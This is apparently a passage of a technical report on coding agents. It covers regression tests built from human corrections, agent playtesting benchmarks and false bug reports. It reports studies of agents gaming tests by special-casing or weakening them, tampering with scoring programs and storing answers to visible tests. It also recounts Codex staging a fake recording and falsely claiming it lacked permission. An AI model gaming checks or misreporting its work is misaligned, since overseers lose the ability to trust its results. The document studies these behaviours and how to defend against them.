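One way to compare the two tests is to delete each of the five reset lines in turn and see which test fails. The narrow test detects one of the five deletions, a mutation score of 20%, while the property test detects all five. The property test also covers any field added later, because it checks every field the bullet has. A field that should differ, such as a serial number, needs an exception.

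The narrow test is still worth keeping because it would fail if a later change made every ordinary bullet pierce, whether new or reused. The property test would pass, because its two bullets would match.

Tools can do part of the widening. *Teralizer* (2025) turns ordinary tests of Java programs into property tests by finding which other inputs take the same path through the code. Its example is a function that returns the absolute value of a number. A test that checks only zero would miss a change that broke the function for every positive number, while the rule that abs(x) = x for all x ≥ 0 would catch it. Because the tool finds these inputs by analyzing the program, a team should run it after the repair.

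In the adversarial approach of *SWE-ABS* (2026), a model writes plausible but wrong repairs that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. In the shooting game, such a repair might reset the piercing field only after a laser shot, even though railgun shots also pierce.

Widening also extends the player's judgement to cases the player never mentioned. The rule "Ordinary bullets never pierce" would forbid the power-up, even though it sounds harmless. An agent should ask a person before adding a rule that goes beyond the complaint, and the person can usually answer in a few seconds.

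### Which corrections convert

Reports of crashes and wrong outputs convert well into tests. Other complaints need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the person perceived, and some cannot be turned into tests at all.

| Correction | What a test can check | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| "It crashes when I pause during the boss fight" | The game keeps running after a pause there | Nothing |
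| "Bullets go through enemies" | The bullet stops at the first enemy | How far the rule extends |
| "The landscape scrolls in jerks" | The largest movement between two frames | Whether the scrolling looks smooth |
| "The menu is slow" | The time it takes to open on a fixed machine | How slow is too slow |
| "The jump feels heavy" | That an approved jump keeps its height and duration | Whether the jump feels right |
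| "Make this castle red" | Nothing worth keeping | Everything |

The jerky scrolling that a person noticed at Phaser shows how to choose a proxy. At 60 frames a second, a landscape that moves two pixels every frame and one that moves eight pixels every fourth frame both cover 120 pixels a second, so a test of average speed gives the same result for both. A test that allows at most three pixels of movement between frames fails on the jerky version and passes on the smooth one. The fail-then-pass check therefore works for proxies too, provided that the team keeps a version the person disliked and one the person accepted. A later landscape could pass and still look bad because of flicker or blur, which the test doesn't measure.

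Zhou and colleagues built a similar sorting step into TellOnce. The system turns a simple requirement into a program that checks it, and sends one that needs interpretation to a language model acting as judge. It keeps a correction as written guidance if it can't produce a reliable check, and leaves the correction inactive if the meaning is unclear. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task, such as the one about the red castle.

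*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how many corrections can become tests, though it covers instructions about writing code rather than complaints about games. The researchers collected 14,902 instructions from the files projects use to direct coding agents. They judged 6,552 of these to be clear, practicable and visible in the resulting files, and produced checking scripts for 4,123, which is 63% of that group and 28% of all the instructions. "Run the linter", for example, is clear but not visible in this sense, because the finished files don't show whether the agent did it.

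### A test compared with a written instruction

Instead of writing a test, a team could add "Always reset every field of a reused bullet" to the agent's instruction file, but this works only if the agent follows the instruction. *Best practices* calls such instructions "advisory" and hooks "deterministic", and warns that Claude ignores instructions when the file gets too long.

An agent may never open an instruction file. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), four agents worked on open-source projects that had rules about contributions written with AI. In the 347 runs where nobody pointed out the rules, the agents opened the relevant file 12 times. Quoting the rule in the task made some agents much better at disclosing that AI had written the code, but three of the four never obeyed a rule against contributing, even when they were shown it. Tools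 load some instruction files automatically, which gives the agent the rules but doesn't ensure that it follows them.

Voria and colleagues compared real changes made by agents with the instruction files in force at the time and found that agents complied more often than not. Agents followed most instructions either always or never. This is partly because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

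Agents comply with corrections more often when their work is checked. Zhou and colleagues took corrections that one user made over two months and tested whether six models would follow them in later tasks. The models satisfied 31.6% of the user's preferences without access to the corrections and 55.0% with the corrections in the context as text. Showing only the relevant corrections made almost no difference, but compliance rose to 70.1% when the system also checked the agent's work against explicit criteria. The test covered only 29 preferences, all from that user. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) found a similar gain on 300 programming tasks, with 88.3% compliance when instructions were turned into executable checks and 67.0% with the instructions alone.

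These systems return an error to the agent and let it try again, so some violations remain when the attempts run out. A correction library required for merging is stricter because it blocks any change that fails the bullet test, however many attempts the agent has used. The agent may then fail to finish its task, which is usually better than merging the violation.

Instructions are still useful. "Reset every field of any reused object" applies even to a particle effect that nobody has written yet, and an agent that follows it never creates the fault. Instructions can also express preferences, such as bright colours or short levels. It makes sense to write both the instruction and the test, but to rely on the test.

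### Mining past repairs

A team starting a library may already have years of corrections in its project history. Programmers save each change with a short message, and many of these messages begin with "fix". *Creating test automation feedback loops with agents and GameDriver* (AI and Games Conference, 2026) announces a workshop by Andrew Fray, a consultant on automated game testing, on building an agent skill that searches this history for fixes that deserve a regression test.

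The commit history makes the fail-then-pass check easy because it contains both versions of the code. An agent can pick a repair that has no test, write one, and run it on the code from just before and just after the change. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related task in *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation*. Their tool, Cleverest, generates test inputs from the commit message and the changed code, and they tried it on 72 changes to eight programs, including the programming language PHP. It performed well even without seeing the code, which suggests that a good commit message contains much of the information needed to write a test.

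An old repair may no longer reflect what anybody wants, so the team should also run each recovered test on the current version. If the test fails, either the fault has come back unnoticed or somebody changed the behaviour on purpose, and a person may have to determine which.

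## How well do agents find faults by playing or using the software?

Every test in a correction library starts with somebody noticing a fault. If agents could find most faults by playing or using the software, people would only have to look for the ones the agents miss. In two benchmarks published in November 2026, the best agents found about 65% and 73% of the faults that researchers had planted. The best agent in an April benchmark found fewer than half. Agents are generally better at reaching the faulty part of a program than at recognising that something there is wrong.

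### How an exercising agent works

*GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) sets out the procedure as an algorithm. At each step, the agent observes the program, chooses an action and compares the result with what it thinks should have happened. If the two differ, it files a report that includes the steps leading up to the fault.

In the platform game, the agent might see the hero standing on the moving bridge, wait for the bridge to turn round, and expect the hero to turn with it. If the next observation shows the hero falling, the agent can report the fall as a possible fault.

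Jiang and colleagues built an agent that tries to reproduce a suspected fault and files a report only if its confidence is high enough. The agent also keeps notes during and between sessions, because without them it kept retesting the same things.

The agent has to judge for itself whether the software is behaving correctly, and it often gets this wrong. It has to infer the right behaviour from any documents the team supplies and from how similar programs work. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tested a Roman numeral converter with the number 421. The converter returned CDXX, which is 420, and the agent noted that it "works normally". In another application, a dialog box failed to close after the user created an item. The agent assumed that it stayed open to let people create several items in a row. That mistake is harder to avoid, because some programs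 do work that way.

### Screen control, programmed interfaces and scripts

The faults an agent can find depend on how it sees and controls the program. An agent with screen control receives screenshots and sends clicks and key presses. It can notice a button that doesn't respond or a label that runs off the edge, and the developers don't have to build anything special for it. But the model needs time to choose each action, which makes fast games difficult, and agents sometimes overlook small or faint controls.

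A programmed interface describes the program's state as text or structured data and accepts commands such as "talk to this character". Maniar and Banatt built one at Riot Games (*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, 2026). Their agent, Buddy, completed the main quest of an unpublished role-playing game without a walkthrough. A run with the small model GPT-5.6 Luna typically cost $0.69. In these runs the player was invincible and won every fight instantly, but Buddy also finished the game once with normal combat.

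Commands like these bypass the player's own controls. When Buddy gives the command to talk to a character, the software finds the character, walks over and opens the conversation, which it could do even if the button a player has to press were missing. Maniar and Banatt accept this in exchange for lower cost and greater speed, and let Buddy take a screenshot when it gets stuck.

A scripted bot follows fixed rules without consulting a model. It costs almost nothing to run, but it checks only what its programmer thought of, and someone has to maintain it. *Can an AI decision model stand in for your manual tester?* (Hamilton, 2026) is a small field report from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams. It compared such a bot with a model called Jev on 21 Snake games written by coding agents, some of them from the shared-pipeline comparison covered in the section on breakage.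 Jev averaged 95.0 points per game to the bot's 72.6 and scored higher on 19 of the 21. Two rounds of games with Jev cost about $12.

Hamilton measured how well the two played and didn't count the faults they found. Although a better player sees more of a game, Jev chose its moves from a list of safe ones that another program had already worked out, and it didn't look at the screen. It might have scored just as well if the game had failed to draw the snake.

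A team can also have an agent explore once, then use a script to repeat its actions. After Buddy completes an objective, a second agent turns the record of the run into a script that needs no model. The script for the whole game takes 7.6 minutes. Some early scripts failed because a character had moved or an item was in a different inventory slot, so the agent runs each script and repairs it until it works. The finished script can go into the library as a test that the quest can be completed, but it won't detect a fault that lets the player continue, such as a castle floating above the ground.

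### Play2Code and PlaytestArena

*GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether playing a game helps agents to write it. In its system, Play2Code, a coding agent writes a browser game from a description. A playtesting agent then plays the game with mouse and keyboard, without seeing the code, and returns a summary and a list of suggested fixes. The coding agent decides which fixes to adopt. The process can run for up to five rounds, and both agents keep notes for later rounds and games.

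Huang and colleagues built a benchmark called PlaytestArena to score the results. It contains descriptions of 200 games in eight genres, each with a rubric written by people. The rubrics list 1,548 expected behaviours, between 5 and 17 per game, such as "the spawned enemies move toward the player's position". A separate agent, running on GPT-5.5, plays each finished game and marks every behaviour as pass or fail. The playtesting agent never sees the rubric.

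Play2Code's games passed 66.8% of the criteria on average across three models. When the same models wrote each game in a single attempt, the average was 29.7%. OpenGame, a system that repeatedly builds and runs a game to remove errors but doesn't play it, reached 52.2%.

Play2Code and OpenGame differ in more than playtesting, including in how they use memory, so comparing them does not isolate the value of playtesting, although Huang and colleagues say it does. In a more convincing experiment, they removed the playtester from Play2Code and had the coding agent reread its own code instead. With GPT-5.4, the score fell from 72.3% to 58.7%. Play2Code cost about $17 per game with this model, compared with $12 for OpenGame.

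The judging agent seems reliable enough to support these comparisons. It agreed with human judges on 87.9% of the criteria, while the humans agreed with each other on 91.4%. Two other models ranked the three methods in the same order when used as judges.

The playtester was less thorough than the gain might suggest. The loop stops early when the playtester is confident that it has completed the game or reached an ending, which can happen even when the game has many faults. The loop stopped before the fifth round in 93.5% of the tasks, yet the finished games failed a third of the criteria.

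### Agents compared with human players

Before building Play2Code, Huang and colleagues tested whether agents could play games. They divided 20 other browser games into 118 levels and gave three models and three people up to 20 attempts at each level. GPT-5.4 passed 82% of the levels at least once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 79%, Kimi K2.5 passed 72%, and the people passed 92%. The gap was widest in platform games, where agents mistimed their jumps. Within ten attempts, the best model passed 66% of those levels and the people passed 87%. The researchers left out action and shooting games because the models respond too slowly for them.

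This comparison matters because an agent that can't pass level two won't find the faults on level three, but it doesn't measure whether agents notice the faults they reach. A smaller experiment is more useful for that. People replaced the agent as playtester on 50 of the PlaytestArena games, and the games scored higher with human feedback in every round. The gap was small at first and grew in later rounds, as people kept finding subtle faults in how the games responded. All 50 were games that Play2Code had improved moderately, so the gap may be different for other games.

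Agents keep better records than people do. Every action and observation goes into a log, so when an agent reports that a game's enemies stand still, a developer can trace the report to particular screens. People usually remember the most striking moments and reconstruct the rest, so a fault is much easier to reproduce from an agent's log than from a person's account.

The models also reported different kinds of problems. GPT-5.4's comments focused on broken functions and unresponsive controls. Sonnet 4.6 commented on matters such as pacing and difficulty about as often as on functional faults, and nearly half of Kimi K2.5's comments were about the game's appearance. A team that uses one model for all its playtesting may therefore get few reports of some kinds of faults.

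### How many faults agents find

PlaytestArena scores the games. Scoring the agents that test them requires a list of known faults to check their reports against. Three benchmarks from 2026 have such a list.

| Benchmark by | Software | What the agent could use | Best agent | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 30 small games | Commands, design documents and source code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 of 124 (48.4%) |
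| Maniar and Banatt | 48 sets of quests in one role-playing game | Commands and screenshots | GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon | 31 of 48 each (64.6%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 web applications | Screenshots, clicks and key presses | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 69 of 95 (72.6%) |

The newer benchmarks used newer models, but they also used different software and different faults, so the rising percentages don't measure progress.

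In the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found only 35.5% of the bugs when it had to play without the documents and code. It found more bugs when it had more information or could take more actions. With 50 actions instead of 500, it found 25.0% even with the documents. It found most of the easy bugs within 300 actions. An easy bug is visible in a single observation, such as a room description that mentions a key in a drawer nobody has opened. Hard bugs require the agent to connect events that are far apart, and it was still finding more of them at 500 actions.

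These percentages are probably too high for bugs in general, because the list of bugs includes only those an agent had already noticed. The agent reported bugs while the games were being developed, and professional testers then removed the false reports.

Maniar and Banatt planted the bugs themselves. Some made a quest impossible to finish, while others were questionable design choices, such as an essential item that appears 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. The agents couldn't read the game's code, but they received a specific quest and a starting location, so they had much less to search than an entire game. Astra also reported 11 bugs that nobody had planted.

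The 95 faults in the web applications come closest to those that programmers make. Wang and colleagues collected 3,595 bug fixes from open-source projects, grouped them into patterns, and had a model add similar faults to other applications. The software around the model made a large difference. Opus 5.5 found 72.6% of the faults when it ran in Claude Code, which has its own planning and memory, but only 42.1% when it ran in a simpler program. The other five models tested in the simpler program found between 6.3% and 27.4%.

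### Getting to a fault without noticing it

Wang and colleagues also tracked the stage at which the agents missed faults. Their figures imply that Claude Code reached all but 5 of the 95 faults, but didn't take the action needed to trigger 11 of them and triggered another 10 without recognising that anything was wrong.

One of the faults disabled a Create button whenever the search box contained text. Finding it required typing a search and then trying to create something, and none of the models in the simpler program found faults of this pattern. Faults several clicks deep were no harder for Claude Code to find than those near the start. It did worse on faults that became visible only on a later screen, finding four out of eight, compared with about three quarters of the others.

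*GUITestScape* (2026), a benchmark for mobile applications, reports that agents struggle with delayed outcomes and with judging whether a screen's layout makes sense. Fault detection improved for every agent tested when separate verifiers judged what the exploring agent had seen. A team can therefore improve its testing without finding a model that navigates better.

Longer runs help less. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 300 actions per application to 500, the share of faults Claude Code found rose by only 3.2 percentage points. Repeating a run is more useful with a weaker model. GLM-5.3-Flash found 24.7% of the faults in an average run and 45.3% in four runs combined. But 18 of the 95 faults were missed by all seven agents in the main comparison, so more agents of the same kind would probably miss many of them too.

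Once an agent has found a fault, it can usually repair it. Claude Code repaired 67 of the 69 faults it had detected. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between finding and repairing bugs when agents searched a project's code instead of using a finished application. They gave agents 100 open-source projects with 4,068 known bugs and asked them to find and repair as many as possible. The best agent repaired 4.7%. On a subset of 684 bugs, the same model repaired 75.3% when it also had the original bug reports.

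The 4.7% understates how well agents find bugs, because an agent received no credit for a genuine bug that wasn't on the list and had to handle many bugs in one session. Even so, the jump to 75.3% shows how much a bug report helps. A person who writes "bullets go through enemies" has already found the bug, which is the hardest part for agents.

### What two developers noticed

Two developers have described what happened when people or models tested their own games. Both accounts are small field reports with no comparison group.

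*AI Strategy vs Human Intuition*, by Yurukusa, describes Spell Cascade, a game that Claude Code wrote and tested for weeks. All the tests passed, but a person who then played for five minutes found three serious faults. Spells hit enemies without any flash or sound, the character moved sluggishly for the first 200 milliseconds, and the game stopped so abruptly when the player died that it seemed to have crashed. The same tests also passed after the repairs.

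Yurukusa concludes that finding such faults takes a human nervous system, but the story doesn't show this. The tests checked things like damage and collisions, and Yurukusa mentions no agent that played the game on the screen. An agent looking at screenshots might well have reported the missing death scene. It would have had more trouble with the sluggish movement, since 200 milliseconds can pass between two screenshots. But once the person complained, the delay was easy to measure and therefore to test.

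In *AI playtesters*, Welty (2026) had language models play the rulers in a strategy game about diplomacy. The models used the same view and controls as a human player and left notes on what was enjoyable or tedious. Ten playtests in four days produced hundreds of notes. Welty found the complaints accurate, including one that a smith who finished a short job stood idle until the player next looked in.

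The remedies the models proposed conflicted with the game's design. They kept asking for automation, such as production queues and trades that complete themselves, but players are supposed to remember their promises, and forgetting or breaking one is part of the diplomacy. Welty therefore decided that automation could stop a job but never start one. The setup partly explains the requests, since the prompt asked what had got in the way and one of the models was playing as a fan of the factory-building game Factorio. Human players hadn't tried the game yet, so nobody knows whether they would complain about the same things.

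One note described a plain bug. After an unknown realm kidnapped a ruler's forgemaster, the ruler's menu showed which realm was holding her. A complaint like that can go into the library as soon as a person confirms it. When a note proposes a new feature, the team should separate the complaint from the proposal, or the agent may write a test for a feature nobody wanted.

### False reports

Agents also report faults that don't exist. When Jiang and colleagues compiled their list of bugs, professional testers rejected 254 of the 378 candidates. Newer agents can be far more accurate. In the role-playing game, a judging model with access to the code confirmed 66 of Astra's 67 reports and reached no verdict on the other. The same judge rejected 6 of Gemini 4 Argon's 56 reports.

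Accuracy was lower in the web applications. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 filed 237 reports, and just under a third matched a planted fault. Wang and colleagues examined 20 of the remaining reports and found that 11 described genuine faults that were already in the applications. If that small sample is typical, about 30% of all reports were false.

In an agent loop, a false report may lead the agent to "repair" correct behaviour and add a test that keeps the mistake in place, which can do more damage than wasting somebody's time. Such a test can satisfy the fail-then-pass check.

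The fake video that Codex made for Luu shows that an agent can also stage the evidence. Codex had first blamed several changes that couldn't have caused the bug, including one from outside the dates it was supposed to search. It then settled on a plausible change and said a test had confirmed it. When Luu asked for a recording from the real application, Codex falsely said it didn't have permission and offered the artificial browser instead. To prevent this, a program outside the agent's control should start the real application and replay the reported steps.

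Luu has since tried several ways to filter out false reports, and nearly all helped. Asking for a recording reduces false reports slightly even if nobody examines it closely, and having an agent review the recording reduces them further. Having agents separately inspect the video and the code that produced it also helps. In the staged case, the code would probably have shown that the browser was artificial. For the same time or money, Luu got better results from reviewers with different instructions, including some told to be contrarian, than from independent repeats of the same check. These are one programmer's observations, without published error rates. Luu also found that fuzzing usually found more bugs, with fewer false reports, than asking a model to look for them.

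A better model doesn't make this checking unnecessary. An acquaintance of Luu spent a day sorting security reports that Anthropic had produced with its powerful Mythos model and found many of them worthless. The model Luu used seemed somewhat weaker, but Luu had a process for rejecting false reports and knew of none that got through.

*PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search code for bugs, uses a stricter filter. A panel of agents must demonstrate each reported bug with input that a real user could supply. Such a demonstration would prove that the dialog box that stayed open doesn't close, but somebody who knows what the application is for would still have to decide whether it should close.

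## Can agents be trusted to write the tests and to obey them?

In most agent loops, the same agents write the code and its tests. Some of those tests will be bad because they check for the wrong behaviour or check almost nothing. These are usually honest mistakes, and a better source of expected results helps reduce them. An agent can also game a good test by making it pass without delivering what the test was meant to check. Addressing this requires limits on what the agent can see and change.

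### How a fault becomes the expected result

Suppose a team asks an agent to add tests to the weapons code before anyone has complained that bullets pass through enemies after a laser shot. The agent fires a laser and then an ordinary bullet, and sees both enemies take a hit. It has no other description of how the game should behave, so it writes `check far.hits == 1`, and the test passes. Months later a player complains, another agent repairs the launch code, and the test fails. The repair looks like a regression, and an agent told to keep every test passing may well undo it.

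This is a fault-enforcing test. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often agents write them. They took 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They planted small faults in the code around each change and kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but a model could detect when it tried to. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, and had it write tests for the changed lines. They ran each test on the faulty and the correct code and sorted the tests into four classes by whether they passed or failed on each version.

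| Class | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.4% to 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 8.4% to 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 41.4% to 69.5% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% to 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the faulty behavior were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that exposed it. One reason is that such tools usually accept a test only if it passes on the code at hand. When that code is faulty, the tool discards every test that would have revealed the fault. The fault-revealing tests in the table exist only because the researchers also kept tests that were still failing when the model ran out of attempts.

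Fault-enforcing tests also last. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 of them, along with their faults, through as many as 49 later pull requests. At the end, 83% to 91% still passed with the fault present. Nearly all the others dropped out because somebody had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven began to detect their fault. The projects' own tests later exposed the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

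In a final experiment, the researchers added one fault and its test at a time until some versions held more than twenty faults. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a test enforcing them, while the projects' own tests could pin down only 14% to 30%. Other faults almost never interfered with a fault-enforcing test.

Every test in the study came from code with a known fault, so 8% to 17% is not the share of bad tests in an ordinary project, where most changes are correct. The faults were small mechanical edits, and real mistakes may look different. The simulation assumed that developers accept the tests without checking them. A stronger model might also notice more faults. But fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones in all three projects, and the acceptance rule is a good reason to expect the same elsewhere.

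A second experiment isolates the effect of seeing the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions to short programming tasks and had five models write tests for them. When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When it wrote them in a fresh conversation with only the task description, they detected 25%. Giving a model the description as well as the code improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own work did not close the gap. Models also wrote better tests from deliberately vague descriptions than from the code.

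Both rates would probably be higher for a current agent, because the five models were small or fairly old and the researchers chose faults that are hard to expose. The difference between the rates matters more, since it appeared in all five models.

### Valid tests that catch little

Keeping the code away from the test writer doesn't solve everything. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line applications and asked for a complete set of tests, with no code to copy mistakes from. For each application, the researchers prepared an average of 74 faulty versions, each breaking one requirement. They also had the same models write the applications from the same specifications.

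| Model | Mutation score | Tests that are valid | Its own programs' pass rate on the reference tests | Cost per set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
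| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The best agents understood the specifications well enough to write programs that passed more than 90% of the reference tests. Nearly all the tests they wrote were valid, meaning that the correct program passes them, but those tests missed about half of the planted faults. Uncertainty about the right behaviour doesn't explain this. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program and see its output, the share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

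A valid test can be weak because it never triggers the fault. In one application, a faulty version of a search command that accepts several files ignored the second file. Sol's tests passed because they all used a single file. A test can also trigger the fault but check too little to detect it. Another faulty version produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus's test requested the right kind of script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned certain commands, which was also true of the wrong script.

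Using several models helps a little. Opus, Sol and Gemini together caught 59% of the faults, against 54% for Opus alone by the same count. The planted faults are narrow by design, so these scores don't show what share of real bugs the models would catch. But the models also had far better specifications than most projects do. On 30 of the applications, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it worked from the developers' own documentation instead.

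Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 changes that five coding agents had made to test files in real projects, based on how the tests check results. In 80.2% of the changes, the checks were weak or missing. The classification relies on the form of the code, so it can't establish whether a particular test would catch a fault, but it does mean that the number of test files is a poor measure of how well a project is tested. Agents also tend to use mocks, which are simple stand-ins for parts of the program. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) warns that tests with mocks are less effective at checking how the real parts work together.

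A few invalid tests do more harm than the 96% in the table suggests. If each test independently has a 96% chance of being valid, all the tests in a set of 20 will be valid only 44% of the time (0.96^20 ≈ 0.44). *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports similar results for four models that wrote sets of tests from specifications. A correct program written by people passed the whole set in only 30% to 56% of cases. Claude Fable 5 did best on this measure, but its sets also rejected the fewest wrong programs, 13%, a figure based on only seven projects. A library that blocks every change that fails a test will therefore sometimes block correct work, unless somebody checks the tests before adding them.

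### What a correction adds

When a player says that an ordinary bullet should stop at the first enemy, the agent gets a test oracle that it could not have derived from the weapons code. A test is usually accepted if it passes on the current code, but this one has to fail there, because the player has said that the current behaviour is wrong. It then has to pass on the repaired code. If the repair is correct, this check admits only fault-revealing tests, one of the four classes that Charoosaei and colleagues distinguish.

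That condition fails, and the advantage of the human oracle is lost, if the test and the repair are based on the same misreading of the correction. Suppose the agent thinks the complaint about the moving bridge is about losing a life, and changes the game to put the hero back on the bridge after a fall. A test that checks whether the hero is on the bridge two seconds after it turns will fail on the old version and pass on the new one, even though the player still sees the hero fall through the planks before reappearing.

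The easiest safeguard is to show the person the expected result in one sentence before adding the test, such as "Two seconds after the turn, the hero is on the bridge." A careful player might object that the hero should never leave the bridge. A short recording of the repaired game would make the mistake obvious.

Most projects will also have many tests that agents wrote from the code alone, and the team should keep these separate from the tests that began as corrections. A repair that breaks a test recording a player's complaint is probably wrong, but if it breaks a test that an agent derived from the old code, the test may need changing instead.

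### Passing without doing the work

Agents game tests in two main ways. In special-casing, the agent writes code that gives the expected answer in the situation the test checks, without implementing the general behaviour. In test weakening, the agent leaves the fault in place and makes the test easier to pass. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, counts deleting or relaxing a check as weakening.

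Gaming is hard to measure because a pass looks the same whether the agent solved the task or gamed the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that no agent can pass honestly. It takes tasks from two existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. One variant changes a single expected value, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agents have instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so every pass is a case of gaming.

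Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, repeated the part with short programming puzzles on newer models.

| Study | Tasks | Model | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Repairs to real projects, one value changed | GPT-5 | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Repairs to real projects, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Repairs to real projects, contradictory tests | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% |
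| Zhong and colleagues | Short puzzles, one value changed | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| Ghosh | Short puzzles, one value changed | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% |
| Ghosh | Short puzzles, one value changed | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% |
| Ghosh | Short puzzles, one value changed | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% |

None of the newer models passed a puzzle with contradictory tests, so Sonnet's rate over both variants was 21.7%. The table shows that models from the same company and generation can differ by a factor of ten in their rates. It doesn't show whether gaming is becoming rarer, because the two studies gave the agents different tools and numbers of attempts, and Ghosh did not test repairs to real projects, where the older models had gamed most.

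The methods of cheating also differed. In the real projects with contradictory tests, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. In Ghosh's puzzles, all 55 cases were special-casing, and no agent left an edited test behind. The agents typically wrote the special case early, on the fourth turn, and in 16 of the 55 cases they wrote it before running any test. Waiting for a long series of failures is therefore not a good way to spot an agent that is about to cheat.

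An impossible task is an extreme case, and most human corrections describe something the agent can fix. The best figures for ordinary tasks come from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which trains Alibaba's models. An automated review of a training run found that agents tampered with tests in 3.7% of attempts, tampered with the program that runs and scores the tests in 8.3%, and fitted code too closely to the visible tests in 30%. These attempts succeeded less often than average. Some of the agents probably took shortcuts because they were stuck, though the figures don't prove it.

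Even when an agent uses no trick to pass its tests, its code may do little else correctly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 large tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests used those features together. Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each type of query as a separate piece that couldn't share information with the others. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates widened with program size, by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code among the worst tenth of runs.

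Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", which is too broad. They found deliberate exploits to be rare, and a database whose parts don't fit together may just be unfinished. In the most blatant exploit, an agent writing a C compiler stored the answers to the visible tests, scoring 97% on those and 0% on the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The outer program kept the version with the stored answers because it selected for the visible score. An agent loop that keeps whichever version passes the most tests would do the same.

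A correction library can also create impossible tasks by accident. If a player asks for a higher jump and an old test requires the original height, an agent can't honestly satisfy both the request and the test. The same conflict arises when a test requires faulty behavior and someone tries to repair the fault. Bad tests therefore lead to gaming, and an agent needs an option other than cheating.

### Clear instructions and a way to stop

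The easiest protection is to add a sentence to the prompt. On the 60 puzzles Ghosh used for comparison, Sonnet 5.5 gamed 22. When the prompt added that an AI reviewer would read the whole session, the number fell to 8. It fell to 6 with a notice that a person would review the work, and to 1 with a plain instruction not to special-case the tests. Sonnet solved the ordinary versions as often as before.

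Zhong and colleagues found equally large effects on the puzzles with contradictory tests, where the strictest of four prompts cut the rate at which GPT-5 gamed the tests from 92% to 1%. But on repairs to real projects, GPT-5 still gamed 54% of the tasks under strict instructions, against 66% under looser ones. Prompt wording is easy to change and worth getting right, but it isn't enough for the sort of work a library protects.

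Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person did more. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's rate on the real projects fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. With this option, agents abandon a few tasks they could have solved, and a person has to answer the flags. That person is useful in a correction library anyway, because somebody has to decide which of two contradictory corrections still holds.

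Asking an agent to report what it changed also helps. When Ghosh had each model write a final report on its changes, the report mentioned the special case in all 55 cases. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus did not mention it in any of their 52 cases. The outer program can request such a report after every task with little overhead. These models had no apparent intention to hide anything, so a team should not count on the same result if later models behave differently.

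### Tests the agent cannot edit

An agent gains nothing by editing a test if the outer program keeps and runs its own copy of the library. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, making the tests read-only left the agents' performance on honest tasks about the same. It worked particularly well against cheating by Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing the tests.

The agent must not be able to change anything that decides the result, including the tests, the program that runs them, its settings and the stored screenshots. FrogNano notes that weakening a test has no effect if the scoring program restores the original file, but other test files in the project remain exposed. In the Qwen Team's figures, agents interfered with the scoring program more than twice as often as with the tests.

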